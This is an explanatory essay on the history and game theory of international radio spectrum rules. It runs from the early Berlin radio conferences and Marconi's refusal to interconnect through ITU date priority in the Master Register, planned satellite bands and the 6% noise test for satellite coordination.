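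According to Krasner, states had little trouble allocating the spectrum before the 1970s because they mainly wanted to avoid interfering with each other. Disputes over shares grew as new technologies changed what each state wanted and how much power it had. Krasner found no agreement on basic principles and no regime for broadcasting across borders or observing other countries from space, and the stronger states did as they pleased. Both activities fit the one-way case. For example, a state can photograph a country that has no satellites without fearing the same in return.

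Power didn't settle everything, however. Krasner acknowledged that poorer countries could use the ITU's rule of one vote per state to press for a share of frequencies and orbital positions, and that richer countries couldn't completely ignore them. Hasenclever and colleagues report that Kai-Uwe Schrogl's later book on satellite communications mostly supported Krasner. Schrogl found that the dominant states had accepted egalitarian principles because they believed these would have little effect. The weaker states then rallied around those principles, but reform came only after their material position had improved.

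Keohane and other institutionalists had instead stressed that states create regimes because they would all be worse off without them. Keohane (2010) notes in *Stephen Krasner* that Krasner admitted the two analyses were logically compatible and objected mainly to the institutionalists' emphasis. In the example with 96 and 59, power may well explain which operator gets 96, but it doesn't explain why the one with 59 stays in its third of the band after the stronger operator has stopped watching. The shared loss from interference explains that better.

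Cowhey (1990), in *The international telecommunications regime*, looks instead at beliefs and interests within states. Experts and governments believed that national monopolies should run telecommunications, and the international rules protected those monopolies and the cartels between them. The "interest" of a state may therefore really be that of its telephone company. Cowhey also criticised an earlier paper by Krasner for relying on sovereignty as an explanation, because if every state is sovereign all the time, sovereignty can't explain why rules change. But Cowhey was writing mostly about telephone, telegram and telex services, where a monopoly could keep a rival out by refusing to connect it, whereas a radio transmitter can cause interference without connecting to anyone else's network.

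Companies can also compensate the losers, as they did when Western Europe chose its second-generation mobile phone standard, GSM. In the early 1980s France, Germany, Italy and Britain had incompatible systems, and by 1986 there were eight competing proposals for a common one. *Governing Transnational Commons Through Strategic Associations* (Iordachescu 2014) describes a compromise in which the operators took a transmission method backed largely by the Scandinavian industry and added modulation and coding technology backed largely by the French and partly by the Germans. Operators from thirteen countries signed an agreement in 1987 to deploy the standard, and it originally included an exchange of patents. Iordachescu credits the industry more than governments or the European Commission. The companies were choosing a standard as well as dividing a band, so the case is better evidence about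 sharing gains than about preventing interference. Still, they increased the total gains and gave several competitors a share, which a pure contest of power would not require.

More recent evidence supports a combination of these explanations. *The International Radio Spectrum Management* (El-Moghazi and Whalley, 2019) drew on 58 interviews with people involved in the ITU's radio work and concluded that no single school of thought could explain it. Powerful countries lobby for their own technologies, but they also share an interest in having the same bands open around the world. Because each developing country has a vote at the ITU, they feel stronger there than in bodies such as the UN Security Council.

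Krasner was probably right that the hardest bargaining is over shares of the spectrum. The claim that cheating is a minor problem is safe only where each side's interference seriously harms the other, as in the battle of the sexes game. A state may be tempted to cheat if its receivers are sheltered from interference, if its transmitter is much stronger than the other side's, or if the other side is using a radio telescope, which doesn't transmit and so can't interfere in return. In those cases, the risk of mutual interference isn't enough to sustain the agreement, and states need another reason to comply.

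## How the first radio treaties came about, 1903 to 1927

Interference gives radio operators good reason to want rules, but it may not be why governments wrote them. In August 1903 nine delegations met in Berlin to prepare what became the first radio treaty. Their chairman, a German postal official named Sydow, told them that his government's proposals were meant first to prevent a monopoly and second to stop stations from disturbing each other.

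### Marconi's refusal and the 1903 conference

In 1903 radio carried Morse code, mainly between ships and the shore. Guglielmo Marconi's company was the strongest in the business. It put its own sets on ships and kept ownership of them, as it still did on the *Titanic* in 1912, according to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Testimony of Guglielmo Marconi*. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, ran stations on the coast and had agreed with the company to use only Marconi equipment there and not to communicate with ships that carried any other. Sydow told the delegates that these stations had left calls from such ships unanswered, according to the minutes in ITU's *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy*.

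A shipowner choosing a set therefore had to consider which stations would answer it. The more stations used only Marconi's equipment, the less a rival's set was worth, however well it worked. Unlike the two railways in the example, which both lose when their tracks don't match, Marconi's company gained from incompatibility, so it had little reason to accept any common standard but its own.

The company's defenders argued, reasonably, that stations were expensive and that a duty to answer everyone would let a rival put cheap sets on ships and rely on Marconi's stations on shore. Lamb, of the British Post Office, suggested that stations might charge more for messages from ships with different equipment. Lieutenant Solari of the Italian navy wanted all countries to adopt a single system for the time being, whichever was best. He said he had no fixed preference but praised Marconi's experiments,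 in which he had received more than 2,000 words from 4,000 km away.

Germany had strategic reasons to object. Britain already dominated the seas and the international telegraph cables. According to a modern introduction to Waterbury's *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (1903), an article by an American delegate, Germany saw a British radio monopoly as a military threat.

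Interference was nonetheless a real problem. Sydow said that with every system then in practical use, two stations within range of each other disrupted each other when they worked with other stations. But *Final Protocol, First International Radio Telegraphic Conference, Berlin, 1903*, reprinted in Howeth (1963), called only for stations to avoid interfering "as far as possible". It was much firmer in requiring coastal stations to accept messages from any ship, whatever its equipment. Seven delegations supported the whole text. Italy objected to several articles, partly because it had promised Marconi to keep the details of his installations secret. Britain had reservations about the duty to exchange messages and about applying the interference rule to government stations that were closed to the public.

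Lamb said Britain was also cautious because companies there could set up stations without accepting any conditions, so the government had no legal means of making them follow a treaty. Parliament gave it that power the following year.

### The Berlin convention of 1906

Thirty states sent delegates to Berlin in October 1906, according to ITU News' *Celebrating the Radio Regulations* (2016). The Department of the Navy's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907), an American edition of the treaty, lists 27 signatories, counting Austria and Hungary separately. Article 3 required ships and coastal stations to exchange messages whatever system each used. Governments could still allow a system that was technically unable to communicate with others, but not one with a device meant only to prevent communication. The convention partly met the complaint about cheap rivals by giving the coastal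 station a charge of up to 60 centimes a word on each message, but it did not add the surcharge Lamb had suggested.

Marconi's defenders had also argued that different systems could not work together reliably. The American delegation replied that the US Navy was using eight systems and had tested them for three years. Tower (1906), in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*, reported that the Navy had found that stations with different equipment worked close together without trouble, while some neighbouring stations with the same equipment disturbed each other.

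The regulations attached to the convention opened two wavelengths to public messages, 300 and 600 metres, or about 1,000 and 500 kHz. Each coastal station had to listen on one of them, and ships normally used 300 metres. The purpose was to help stations find each other, so that a ship's operator approaching an unfamiliar coast would know which wavelength to call on. But putting all this traffic on two wavelengths made interference more likely. The convention's only protection against interference was Article 8, which required stations to avoid disturbing others "as far as possible". Article 8 also applied to naval and military stations, which were exempt from almost every other rule.

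Governments had to send details of their stations to the telegraph union's bureau in Berne, including their location, call letters, range, wavelengths, hours and charges. They reported changes in the first ten days of each month. The bureau printed the list and made sure that no two stations used the same call letters. The list was a directory where ships could look up whom to call and what it would cost. Unlike an entry in today's Master Register, a listing gave a station no claim to its wavelength.

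The convention's only real sanction was loss of access to the network. If a ship repeatedly broke the rules and its own government ignored complaints, another country could tell its coastal stations to refuse the ship's messages. Members could also set their own terms for messages from stations in countries that had not joined. A shipping country therefore had the same sort of reason to comply as tanker owners had when ports began to demand certificates. The exception was distress calls, which every station had to answer.

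Britain and Italy had contracts with Marconi that conflicted with the treaty, so the conference allowed exemptions. A government could exempt some coastal stations from Article 3 if it opened others that served the same area and accepted everyone's messages. Eighteen signatories gave up this option at once. The nine that kept it included Britain, Italy, France and Japan. Italy also announced that it would not ratify the treaty until its contracts with Marconi ended, unless it could negotiate an earlier date.

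The fiercest argument was over whether ships should have to answer other ships. The Americans had considered such a duty unenforceable in 1903, but now they insisted on it. According to Tower, the chief British delegate said his side would fight them "tooth and nail". The Americans won an almost unanimous vote, and the conference moved the duty into a separate agreement so that Britain could sign the rest. Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal stayed out of that agreement.

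After this victory, the United States took more than five years to ratify the convention. Howeth's *Achievement of Federal Regulation* (1963), a chapter of a US Navy history, describes how commercial and amateur operators opposed federal regulation and found sympathy in Congress.

Interference was meanwhile getting worse in the United States, but operators did not become more careful. Howeth (1963) recounts in *Renewed Efforts to Establish Control* that operators at commercial stations tried to block each other's traffic, and that many amateurs deliberately disrupted government and commercial messages. Ryan (2012), in *The ITU and the Internet's Titanic Moment*, quotes the log of the government ship *McCulloch* from November 1909. A United Wireless operator broke into the ship's official message, boasting that his signal was stronger and would drown it out. The message arrived 50 minutes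 after the ship first sent it. The interference was one-way, and the ship could not retaliate because its signal was weaker.

### What the *Titanic* changed

Ryan also repeats a story that the *Californian*, a ship close to the *Titanic* when it sank on 15 April 1912, missed its distress calls because the two ships used rival radio companies. But the *Californian*'s operator, Cyril Evans, worked for Marconi. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Testimony of Cyril F. Evans* records that he had no assistant, had been on duty on and off since about seven in the morning, and went to bed at half past eleven at night. Marconi himself told the inquiry that his company's operators had instructions to give equal attention to distress calls from ships with other systems, and that company rules could not conflict with those of the 1906 convention, which had been in force since 1908.

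The disaster therefore exposed a different weakness. No rule required a ship with one operator to keep someone listening at night. After a radio call helped save more than 1,200 people from a collision in 1909, Congress had left a similar gap by requiring large passenger ships to carry radio equipment without ensuring that anyone was there to operate it.

The 1912 radio conference was already planned when the *Titanic* sank. Delegates had agreed in 1906 to meet in London in 1911, and the conference eventually opened seven weeks after the sinking. The US Senate had also approved the 1906 convention on 3 April 1912, before the ship sailed, according to the website United States Early Radio History. But the disaster did attract attention. *The International Conference* (1912), an article in the Marconi company's magazine, The Marconigraph, reported that discussion of radio's role in maritime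 disasters had greatly increased public interest in the meeting.

The new treaty, reproduced in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1913), put the duty of ships to communicate with each other into its main text. Of the six governments that had stayed out of the separate agreement in 1906, all but Mexico signed. The treaty also made 600 metres the normal wavelength for ships and required ships and coastal stations to be able to use 300 and 600 metres. ITU News credits the conference with a common wavelength for distress calls and regular periods of radio silence when operators had to listen for them. The sinking of the *Titanic* was probably the main reason for the listening rules, but governments had been arguing over the duty to communicate since 1903, and most had accepted it six years before the ship sank.

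### The United States in 1926 and 1927

Broadcasting put many more stations on the air. In the United States, the Commerce Secretary, Herbert Hoover, licensed them under a 1912 law and assigned their frequencies, but a court of appeals ruled in 1923 that he must license anyone who met the law's requirements. In April 1926 a federal court in Illinois ruled in favour of Zenith, a radio manufacturer whose Chicago station had defied its assigned frequency and hours, holding that Hoover could not add his own conditions to a licence. The Justice Department agreed, and stations became free to choose their own frequencies, power and hours. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US courts, describes the result as chaos.

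Almost 200 new stations went on the air between July 1926 and February 1927, according to the Supreme Court's ruling in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). Existing stations moved to other frequencies and raised their power. The Court wrote that "with everybody on the air, nobody could be heard," but it did not say how many listeners lost which programmes.

The threat of interference deters a station that already has a clear frequency to lose, but it might not keep a newcomer away. In the 36 MHz example, two operators that both used the whole band got 34 Mbit/s each. That is a heavy loss for a station that had the band to itself, but a newcomer gets nothing by staying off the air, so it does better by joining in. These rates don't describe 1920s broadcasting, but the incentive was similar.

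In November 1926 an Illinois court offered another remedy. The *Chicago Tribune*'s station, WGN, had sued the Oak Leaves station for moving too close to its frequency. The court sided with WGN because it had used the frequency first and built up an audience there. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990) describes the ruling as recognising private property in spectrum under common law, the law that judges develop case by case. Congress instead passed the Radio Act, which President Coolidge signed on 23 February 1927. The Act set up the Federal Radio Commission to license stations according to the "public interest, convenience or necessity".

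Hazlett (2024), in *Abolish the FCC*, argues that broadcasting was fairly orderly until 1926. He rejects the usual explanation that private broadcasting had failed and the government had to rescue it. As an example of that view, he quotes a Supreme Court statement that leaving frequencies to the private sector before 1927 had produced chaos. An excerpt from his book *The Political Spectrum*, published by Clemson University (2017), describes a radio evangelist who told Hoover not to expect the Almighty to abide by his "wave length nonsense" but still returned to her place on the dial. According to a review from the Hoover Institution, Hazlett argues that interference spread because Hoover stopped enforcing frequency rights that the government had previously upheld.

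Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum in the 1934 Communications Act*, argues that the Radio Act of 1927 served the people who wanted it. Large stations expected a public-interest test to keep out new competitors, and Hoover wanted more say over who broadcast. In a 1959 paper, the economist Ronald Coase had instead attributed the law to a policy error. Hazlett replies that Congress re-enacted the whole law in 1934, after seven years of seeing how it worked. This makes a mistake less likely, though legislators can repeat mistakes.

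Hazlett argues persuasively that there were other options in 1927 besides chaos and a licensing commission. Courts might have protected the earlier user of a frequency, as they did in Oak Leaves, but they had only a few months to try. Even on his account, somebody had to enforce a rule about who could use which frequency, because the harm from interference was not enough to keep stations apart.

The episode is a flawed natural experiment. Radio was booming, so some of the new stations would have appeared without the Zenith ruling. Others may have rushed to claim a frequency before Congress acted. There were also far more American broadcasters than states, and many had little to lose from a bad reputation.

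### Washington in 1927 and Atlantic City in 1947

Governments faced a similar problem across borders when they met in Washington later in 1927, because they now had to fit broadcasting and aircraft alongside ships and fixed stations. According to ITU News, the conference divided frequencies from 10 kHz to 60 MHz among the different services and required notification of any station that could cause international interference. Rancy (2020), in *The global framework for managing the radio-frequency spectrum*, calls this the first table of frequency bands for compatible services. The table kept different kinds of station apart, whereas the 1906 regulations had mainly brought stations together on common wavelengths.

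But two broadcasters in neighbouring countries could still choose the same frequency within the broadcasting band. The conference therefore required new stations to avoid disturbing existing ones. Together with notification, this rule let each side know who should move. It was much the same as the Illinois court's answer a year earlier and had the same drawback, since countries that started late had to fit around those already there. The conference also left open who would decide whether a newcomer had caused the interference.

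In 1947 a conference in Atlantic City created the Master Register, procedures for entering stations in it, and the International Frequency Registration Board to administer the rules. The Board and the Bureau divide that body's work today. The United States had also wanted a supranational agency to open telecommunications markets. Tworek and Müller, in their *Introduction* to a collection of articles on the history of communications, explain that European and Commonwealth governments saw this as a bid for American dominance and blocked it. Those governments still accepted a common register of frequencies, though some of them would soon be jamming each other's broadcasts.

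### Why governments agreed

Fear of Marconi's market power explains the 1906 convention better than interference does. It accounts for Germany's priorities, the treaty's central article, and the resistance of Britain and Italy, which had contracts to protect. Those two governments often presented their objections as technical. Tworek and Müller describe both sides doing the same with their political positions in the 1940s. Marconi's market power also delayed the rules, because the conference had to weaken them to get Britain and Italy to sign.

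Disasters had a narrower effect. They made it easier to pass rules on equipment and listening, which clearly benefited passengers, and they may have led reluctant governments to act sooner. The main dispute, over who had to answer whom, was well under way before the 1909 collision or the loss of the *Titanic*.

Interference became a stronger motive as the number of users grew. By 1927 governments were willing to accept frequency limits that they had not attempted in 1906. This fits the theory that shared harm makes states want an agreement, but the American experience suggests that the harm alone would not have made every operator comply with one.

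A government also needed power over its own operators before it could promise anything on their behalf. Britain lacked that power in 1903 and obtained it before signing in 1906. The United States lost its power to assign frequencies in 1926 and regained it a few months before the Washington conference. Even when a state has an interest in avoiding interference, the operators who decide whether to stay on their frequency may not share it.

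## What an entry in the Master Register protects

The 1927 rule that new stations must avoid disturbing existing ones works only if governments can agree on which station came first. Today they check the Master Register. An administration that follows the ITU's procedures gets a dated entry that gives it a claim against later users of the frequency. This claim is probably the most valuable thing the ITU can give a state in return for complying. It is available even for users who cannot retaliate, such as radio telescopes, which only receive signals, because an administration may register the frequencies they use.

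### How the Bureau examines a notice

Article 8 of the Radio Regulations sets out the rights that come with an entry, and Article 11 explains how to get one. The Dutch government publishes the English text of both as ITU's *Radioreglement 1979* (2023). Under No. 7.5A, a station gets no priority from starting before its administration has begun the required coordination, or before notification where no coordination is required. Priority under the treaty depends on who followed the procedure first, whereas the Illinois court that protected WGN in 1926 looked at who used the frequency first.

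The Bureau examines complete notices in the order it receives them. If a later notice has a technical bearing on an earlier one, the Bureau must reach a finding on the earlier notice before it acts on the later one.

The Bureau first checks, under No. 11.31, that the assignment fits the frequency table and the other rules for that band. *ITU Radio Regulatory Framework for Small Satellite Design and Operation* gives examples of these rules, such as power limits and the lowest angle above the horizon at which an antenna may point. This examination does not cover the probability of harmful interference. If a station on the ground needs no coordination and its band has no plan, the Bureau examines nothing further, so it can record the station without calculating whether it will interfere with neighbouring stations.

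Under No. 11.32, the Bureau checks whether the administration has completed any coordination the treaty requires. If it has, the Bureau records the assignment in the Master Register and lists the administrations that took part. But the Bureau can sometimes record an assignment even when the administrations fail to agree.

Suppose country A files for a satellite network in 2020, and country B files in 2022 for one close enough to interfere with it. They try to coordinate but can't agree, and B notifies its assignments anyway. The Bureau must then estimate the probability of harmful interference under No. 11.32A. If the finding is unfavourable, the Bureau returns the notice to B. If B resubmits the notice and insists, the Bureau must record B's assignments, with a note that A's assignments were the reason for the unfavourable finding.

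B may now operate. But if its satellite causes harmful interference to A's recorded assignments, B must eliminate the interference as soon as it receives a report with the details. If A has not brought its own network into use by 2027, when its seven years run out, the Bureau reviews the finding against B. A's earlier date therefore determines which of them has to give way if interference occurs, but it doesn't let A block B's launch.

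### A claim against later users

Under No. 8.3, any recorded assignment with a favourable finding under No. 11.31 has the right to international recognition, which means other administrations must take it into account. Under No. 4.3, anyone who makes a new assignment, or changes the frequency or another basic characteristic of an existing one, must avoid causing harmful interference to recorded stations that follow the rules.

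This right belongs to the administration, and an operator benefits only through its government. Others may still use the frequency wherever they cause no harmful interference. Date priority does not oblige foreign regulators to let the administration's satellites serve customers in their countries, and some regulators set it aside when they license satellites for their own territory.

An entry's date also matters only between services of equal rank. Matas and Henri explain that the frequency table makes each service either primary or secondary in a given band. A secondary service must not cause harmful interference to a primary one and cannot claim protection from it. A secondary station with a thirty-year-old entry therefore must give way to a primary station that started last month. Conferences can change the table, and after each one the Bureau reviews its findings to fit the new allocations,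 so an entry's protection depends on its allocation staying in place.

No. 4.4 of ITU's *Radioreglement 1979*, as revised in 2019, lets an administration assign a frequency contrary to the table or other rules only if the station does not cause harmful interference to stations that follow the rules and does not claim protection from interference they cause. The Bureau records such an assignment for information only, and only if the administration undertakes to respect No. 4.4. If the station causes harmful interference to one that follows the rules, it must stop the interference immediately once told, even if it was there first.

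This arrangement suits a station whose signal hardly crosses the border. Its government can use the frequency without waiting for a conference to change the table, and no neighbour is worse off. It suits a satellite operator much less. Allison (2023), in *ITU's Evolving Regulatory Regime for Satellite Registration*, calls recognition "mission critical" for space systems because they must work for many years at great distances. An operator can't easily borrow hundreds of millions of dollars for a satellite that must give way to any newcomer with a proper entry.

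Recognition is thus unavailable to those who don't comply, which is the feature that made the tanker certificates effective. But the Bureau judges each assignment separately. None of the examinations in Article 11 covers the state's conduct on other frequencies, so a government can jam a neighbour's broadcasts and still obtain recognition for its weather satellites. The prospect of an entry therefore gives a government good reason to file the papers and coordinate a station that needs protection, but a weaker reason to avoid interfering with other states' stations.

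### How long the claim lasts

An entry does not give a country permanent rights to a frequency. Allison notes that a permanent grant would be contrary to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bars states from appropriating any part of space. In Resolution 2, ITU members declare that registering and using frequencies for space services does "not provide any permanent priority" for any country. They add that countries with registered frequencies need to take all practicable measures to make room for other countries' new systems, especially those of developing countries. SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, a study of solar power satellites, quotes an earlier resolution that said only that registration "should not" provide permanent priority.

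The holder must also use the frequency. For a geostationary network, this means putting a satellite that can transmit or receive on that frequency at the notified position within seven years and keeping it there for 90 days in a row. If the operator later stops using the frequency for more than six months, its administration must inform the Bureau, and the operator must resume use within three years of the day it stopped. This period is shorter if the administration reports late. A holder that doesn't meet these requirements can lose the entry.

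Large constellations needed a different rule, because no operator could launch thousands of satellites in seven years, but a single satellite seemed too little to justify a claim for all of them. Allison describes the compromise that a conference reached in 2019. One satellite is enough to meet the seven-year deadline, but in the main communications bands the operator must then have 10% of the constellation in orbit two years after that deadline, half after five years and all after seven. If the operator falls behind, the Bureau reduces the recorded assignments.

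ITU's *Resolution 4 (Rev.WRC-03)* (2003) formally limits a satellite's frequency assignment to the period for which its owner designed the network, even if the frequency is in constant use. The administration can extend that period by writing to the Bureau more than three years before it ends, provided that the assignment's other basic characteristics stay the same. It can also replace the satellite with a different model at the same position and on the same frequency, and the Bureau will approve the change if it does not make interference with others more likely. If the administration does nothing, even after the Bureau invites it to cancel the assignment, the Bureau adds a symbol to the entry showing that it no longer conforms to the resolution.

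The law grants no permanent priority, as Resolution 2 states, but in practice an operator that keeps replacing its satellites can hold a position for decades. A newcomer could therefore wait a very long time for a good position to become free.

### Why a date works

The hawk–dove game helps to explain why governments respect a date, even though it has no obvious connection with merit or need. The biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues developed the game in the 1970s to understand why animals often settle contests over food or territory without a serious fight. It has the same structure as the game of chicken.

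Two operators want the same channel, which is worth 4. Each can insist on it, like a hawk, or give way if the other insists, like a dove. If both give way, they share the channel and get 2 each. If both insist, they fight by transmitting over each other until one gives up. Each is equally likely to win 4 or lose 6, so a fight is worth (4 − 6)/2, or −1, to each on average.

| | B insists | B gives way |
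|---|---|---|
| A insists | −1, −1 | 4, 0 |
| A gives way | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

Sharing every time would be pleasant but isn't stable, because an operator that insists when everyone else gives way gets 4 instead of 2. Constant fighting isn't stable either, since an operator can avoid the loss of 1 by giving way. If nothing distinguishes the two operators, each will end up insisting some of the time. Let p be the probability that an operator insists. Against such an opponent, insisting is worth

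−1 × p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 − 5p

and giving way is worth

0 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 2p

The two are equal when p is 2/3. Each operator then gets 2/3 on average, and four in nine encounters end in a fight.

Now suppose that the first-comer always insists and the latecomer always gives way, so nobody fights. If each operator is the first-comer in half of its encounters, it gets 4 in those and 0 in the rest. That averages 2, three times as much as before.

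An aggressive operator that always insists does worse than this. It gets 4 when it is first, but when it is second the first-comer won't move and it gets −1, so its average is 1.5. A meek operator that always gives way shares the channel when it is first and gets nothing when it is second, for an average of 1. Since both do worse than an operator that follows the rule, the rule is strictly self-enforcing as long as the others follow it.

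The opposite rule, which gives the channel to the latecomer, would be just as stable in this game, and so would a rule that gave it to the country whose name came first in the alphabet. In real life, nobody would build a satellite under the latecomer rule, because the next applicant could evict them. The game shows that some rule is better than none, but not why people choose a particular one.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, offered an answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if they hadn't agreed on a place. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all said they would go at noon. These choices are better than many others only because each person can expect the other to think of them too. Giving priority to whoever came first stands out in the same way, which may be why both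 the Illinois judge and the delegates in Washington settled on it.

Robert Sugden, another economist, applied this idea to property in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). He used the hawk–dove game to argue that people can come to respect possession as a convention, without a state to enforce it. In a later article he described a village on the Yorkshire coast where people collected driftwood after storms. The first person onto a stretch of beach could gather the wood into a pile and mark it with two stones. Others left the pile alone, but anyone could take it if it was still there after two more high tides. A satellite filing similarly reserves a claim for a limited time, in this case seven years.

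Sugden's villagers could see the stones that marked a claim, and governments need an equally visible sign of who came first. Without one, two states may each believe they were first, and both will insist. If this happened in a quarter of encounters, the average payoff in the example would fall from 2 to 1.25. The Bureau's published dates of receipt remove most of the doubt about who was first. A rule that gave each frequency to the country that needed it most might be fairer, but governments would have to argue about need every time.

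A recorded date also deters the latecomer only if it would lose more by fighting than it could win. With a prize of 4 and a loss of 6, it gives way. But if a hill sheltered the latecomer's receivers, so that it would lose only 2 in a failed fight, insisting would gain it (4 − 2)/2, or 1, on average, and the date alone would not stop it. The same problem arises with one-way interference. A recorded date establishes that the telescope's government is in the right, but the intruder needs some other reason to care, such as a regulator that can withdraw its licence.

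### The advantage of the rich

Each side averages 2 only if each comes first half the time. Countries with space programmes come first far more often than those without. If A comes first in nine encounters out of ten, it averages 3.6 and B averages 0.4, which is less than the 2/3 B would get with no rule. B would be better off under the rule only if it came first more than one time in six.

Yet B still does best to respect A's earlier date, because it loses nothing by giving way and loses 1 by fighting. A convention can therefore survive even if it leaves one side worse off than anarchy would. The comparison overstates how well poor countries would do under anarchy, since a country without a satellite couldn't compete there either. But it shows that their acceptance of date priority doesn't prove that the rule treats them well.

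Eight countries on the equator, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, tried to change the rule in December 1976. In the Bogotá Declaration, they claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory, which they considered a natural resource. They argued that this orbit depends on the Earth's gravity and so is not part of outer space. Under their claim, anyone who wanted to keep a satellite above them would need their permission. They also complained that the existing arrangements favoured countries with the money and technology to fill the orbit.

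Other governments rejected the claim to own the orbit, and the legal argument for it was weak. The claim relied on the orbit's dependence on Earth's gravity, but the Moon's orbit depends on it too. The Outer Space Treaty also bans national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The complaint about unequal access was much harder to dismiss, because the ban on appropriation by use applies equally to countries that got there early.

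Article 44 of the ITU Constitution addresses that complaint. No. 196 describes radio frequencies and their associated orbits as "limited natural resources". Members must use them rationally, efficiently and economically so that countries may have equitable access, taking into account developing countries' particular needs and each country's geography. The reference to geography probably owes something to the equatorial states, though it gives them no special rights. The clause doesn't define an equitable share, and it requires governments only to "bear in mind" the principle. A country can't use No. 196 alone to make another give up a good orbital position.

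### Bands planned in advance

The ITU responded by exempting some bands from first-come, first-served registration. Matas and Henri explain that under a plan, each country has a predetermined orbital position and the free use of a certain amount of spectrum there, at any time. A country without a satellite programme can leave its share unused for thirty years and still have the right to use it. In 1988, a conference adopted the main plan for fixed-satellite services, which connect stations at fixed points on the ground. The expiry rule in Resolution 4 does not apply to this plan.

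In the game's terms, a plan treats each country as the first-comer in its own assigned place. The convention is just as easy to follow, because both sides can still look up who has to give way, but priority no longer depends on who was able to file first.

Plans also have drawbacks. Spectrum that a government is saving for later carries no traffic now, and Matas and Henri acknowledge that efficiency and equity are "not always compatible". A guaranteed position is of limited use to a country that can't pay for a satellite. According to Allison, the plans for space services cover only some broadcasting-satellite and fixed-satellite bands, while most spectrum and orbital positions remain first come, first served.

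The plans have also not fully protected the countries they were meant for. They have procedures for making changes and adding systems, and newer systems can cause problems for an allotment that a country has not yet used. In 2023 ITU members adopted temporary measures to help "severely impacted national allotments" in the fixed-satellite plan. They also revised two older resolutions intended to improve equitable access, one for that plan and one for satellite broadcasting. This suggests that a reserved position needs further work to stay usable.

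Shortwave broadcasters use a third method. Their signals can cross continents, and the best frequencies change with the seasons. Under Article 12 of the Radio Regulations, which is based on equal rights for all countries, administrations submit new schedules twice a year. The Bureau looks for clashes and publishes draft schedules two months and one month before the season begins, and the broadcasters or their governments try to resolve any clashes among themselves. The procedure favours continuity where practicable, but broadcasters don't build up priority through entries in the Master Register as satellite networks do. This is reasonable for transmitters that can change frequency between seasons, but few investors would pay for a satellite if its position could be renegotiated every six months.

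The argument about fairness has since moved to lower orbits, where a few large constellations could leave little room for later ones. In 2022 ITU members called for urgent studies of the growing use of these orbits, including equitable access to them (European Space Policy Institute [ESPI], 2024). The existing plans give each country a position in the geostationary orbit, so they reserve nothing comparable for latecomers in lower orbits.

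Date priority also gives states a reason to file for satellites they may never build, because their place in the queue depends on when they file, not when they launch. The seven-year deadline limits how long such a filing can last, but until then later applicants have to treat it as a real network.

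## How administrations negotiate satellite coordination

A government that files for a new satellite usually finds other filings nearby, some for working satellites and some for unbuilt ones. Article 9 of the ITU's Radio Regulations requires the government to coordinate with the governments behind those filings before it notifies the Bureau of the satellite's frequencies or starts to use them. The steps vary with the orbit and the service, and are easiest to follow for two geostationary networks in a band without a plan.

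### The request and its date

The newcomer's coordination request describes the area the network will serve and the ground stations it will work with. The date of receipt affects every later step, so detailed rules determine how it is set. Under the ITU's Rules of Procedure (2025), a request that lacks mandatory information gets no formal date until the missing information arrives. If the Bureau only doubts that a figure is correct, the administration can keep its original date by answering within 30 days. If two requests arrive on the same day, the Bureau takes each into account when it examines the other.

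The Bureau checks the request against the frequency table, identifies which administrations it may affect, and publishes the request with their names. In March 2026 this was still taking 14 months instead of the required four (ITU, *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board*, 2026). By July 2026 the ITU Council had decided to strengthen the Bureau's space department for two years to clear the backlog (ITU, *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion*, 2026).

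The delay leaves the newcomer less time, because its seven years for bringing the network into use are already running. If publication takes 14 months and neighbours then have four months to comment, five and a half years remain for the talks, construction and launch, ten months less than if publication had been on time. Those ten months can matter if the satellite is late. The Australian operator Optus ordered a satellite in June 2020 and expected delivery almost three years later, but the date has slipped to August 2027.

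Neighbours can start talking before the formal publication, since the Bureau puts filings on its website as it receives them. But the newcomer can't hold anyone to a deadline until the Bureau publishes the request.

### The 6% test

Every radio receiver picks up some noise from its own electronics, the ground and the sky. Engineers express this noise as a temperature, because a warm object gives off radio noise in proportion to how warm it is. The usual test for two geostationary networks is whether the newcomer would raise the other network's noise temperature by more than 6%. Appendix 5 of the Radio Regulations contains the threshold and Appendix 8 the method. For a signal coming down from the newcomer's satellite to a dish that belongs to its neighbour, the increase is

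ΔT = (p × g) / (k × l)

Here p is the power per hertz that the satellite sends towards the dish, including the focusing effect of the satellite's antenna. The dish amplifies signals from the satellite's direction by a factor of g, and the signal weakens by a factor of l on the way down. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts power into temperature.

Suppose that A has a satellite in orbit and B wants to put one three degrees away. B's signal, at 12 GHz, is as strong at A's dish as if it came from a 100-kilowatt transmitter radiating equally in all directions. (The real transmitter can be far weaker, because its antenna concentrates the power.) Spread over 36 MHz, that makes p about 0.0028 watts per hertz. Over 38,000 km the signal weakens by a factor of 3.65 × 10²⁰. A's dish points at A's own satellite, but three degrees to the side it still amplifies a signal about 51 times. So

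ΔT = (0.00278 × 51) / (1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 3.65 × 10²⁰) = 28 kelvins

If A's noise temperature is 150 kelvins, this is a rise of 19%, and B has to coordinate with A. To keep the rise within 6%, or 9 kelvins, B would have to cut its power by more than two thirds or move its satellite to about 4.7 degrees from A's. Signals going up need a similar calculation, because B's ground stations may interfere with A's satellite.

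The threshold is low. In the earlier example of a 36 MHz channel with a signal ten times the noise, a user with the channel to itself got 125 Mbit/s. With 6% more noise it would get 122, and with 19% more it would get 117. Few people would call either loss harmful interference. Governments need to talk once the threshold is exceeded, but the interference would have to be much worse before one could demand that the other stop. The test therefore flags many pairs of networks that could operate together without trouble. It can also miss a gradual build-up, since it considers one newcomer at a time. Five newcomers that each added 5% would raise A's noise by a quarter without any of them exceeding the threshold.

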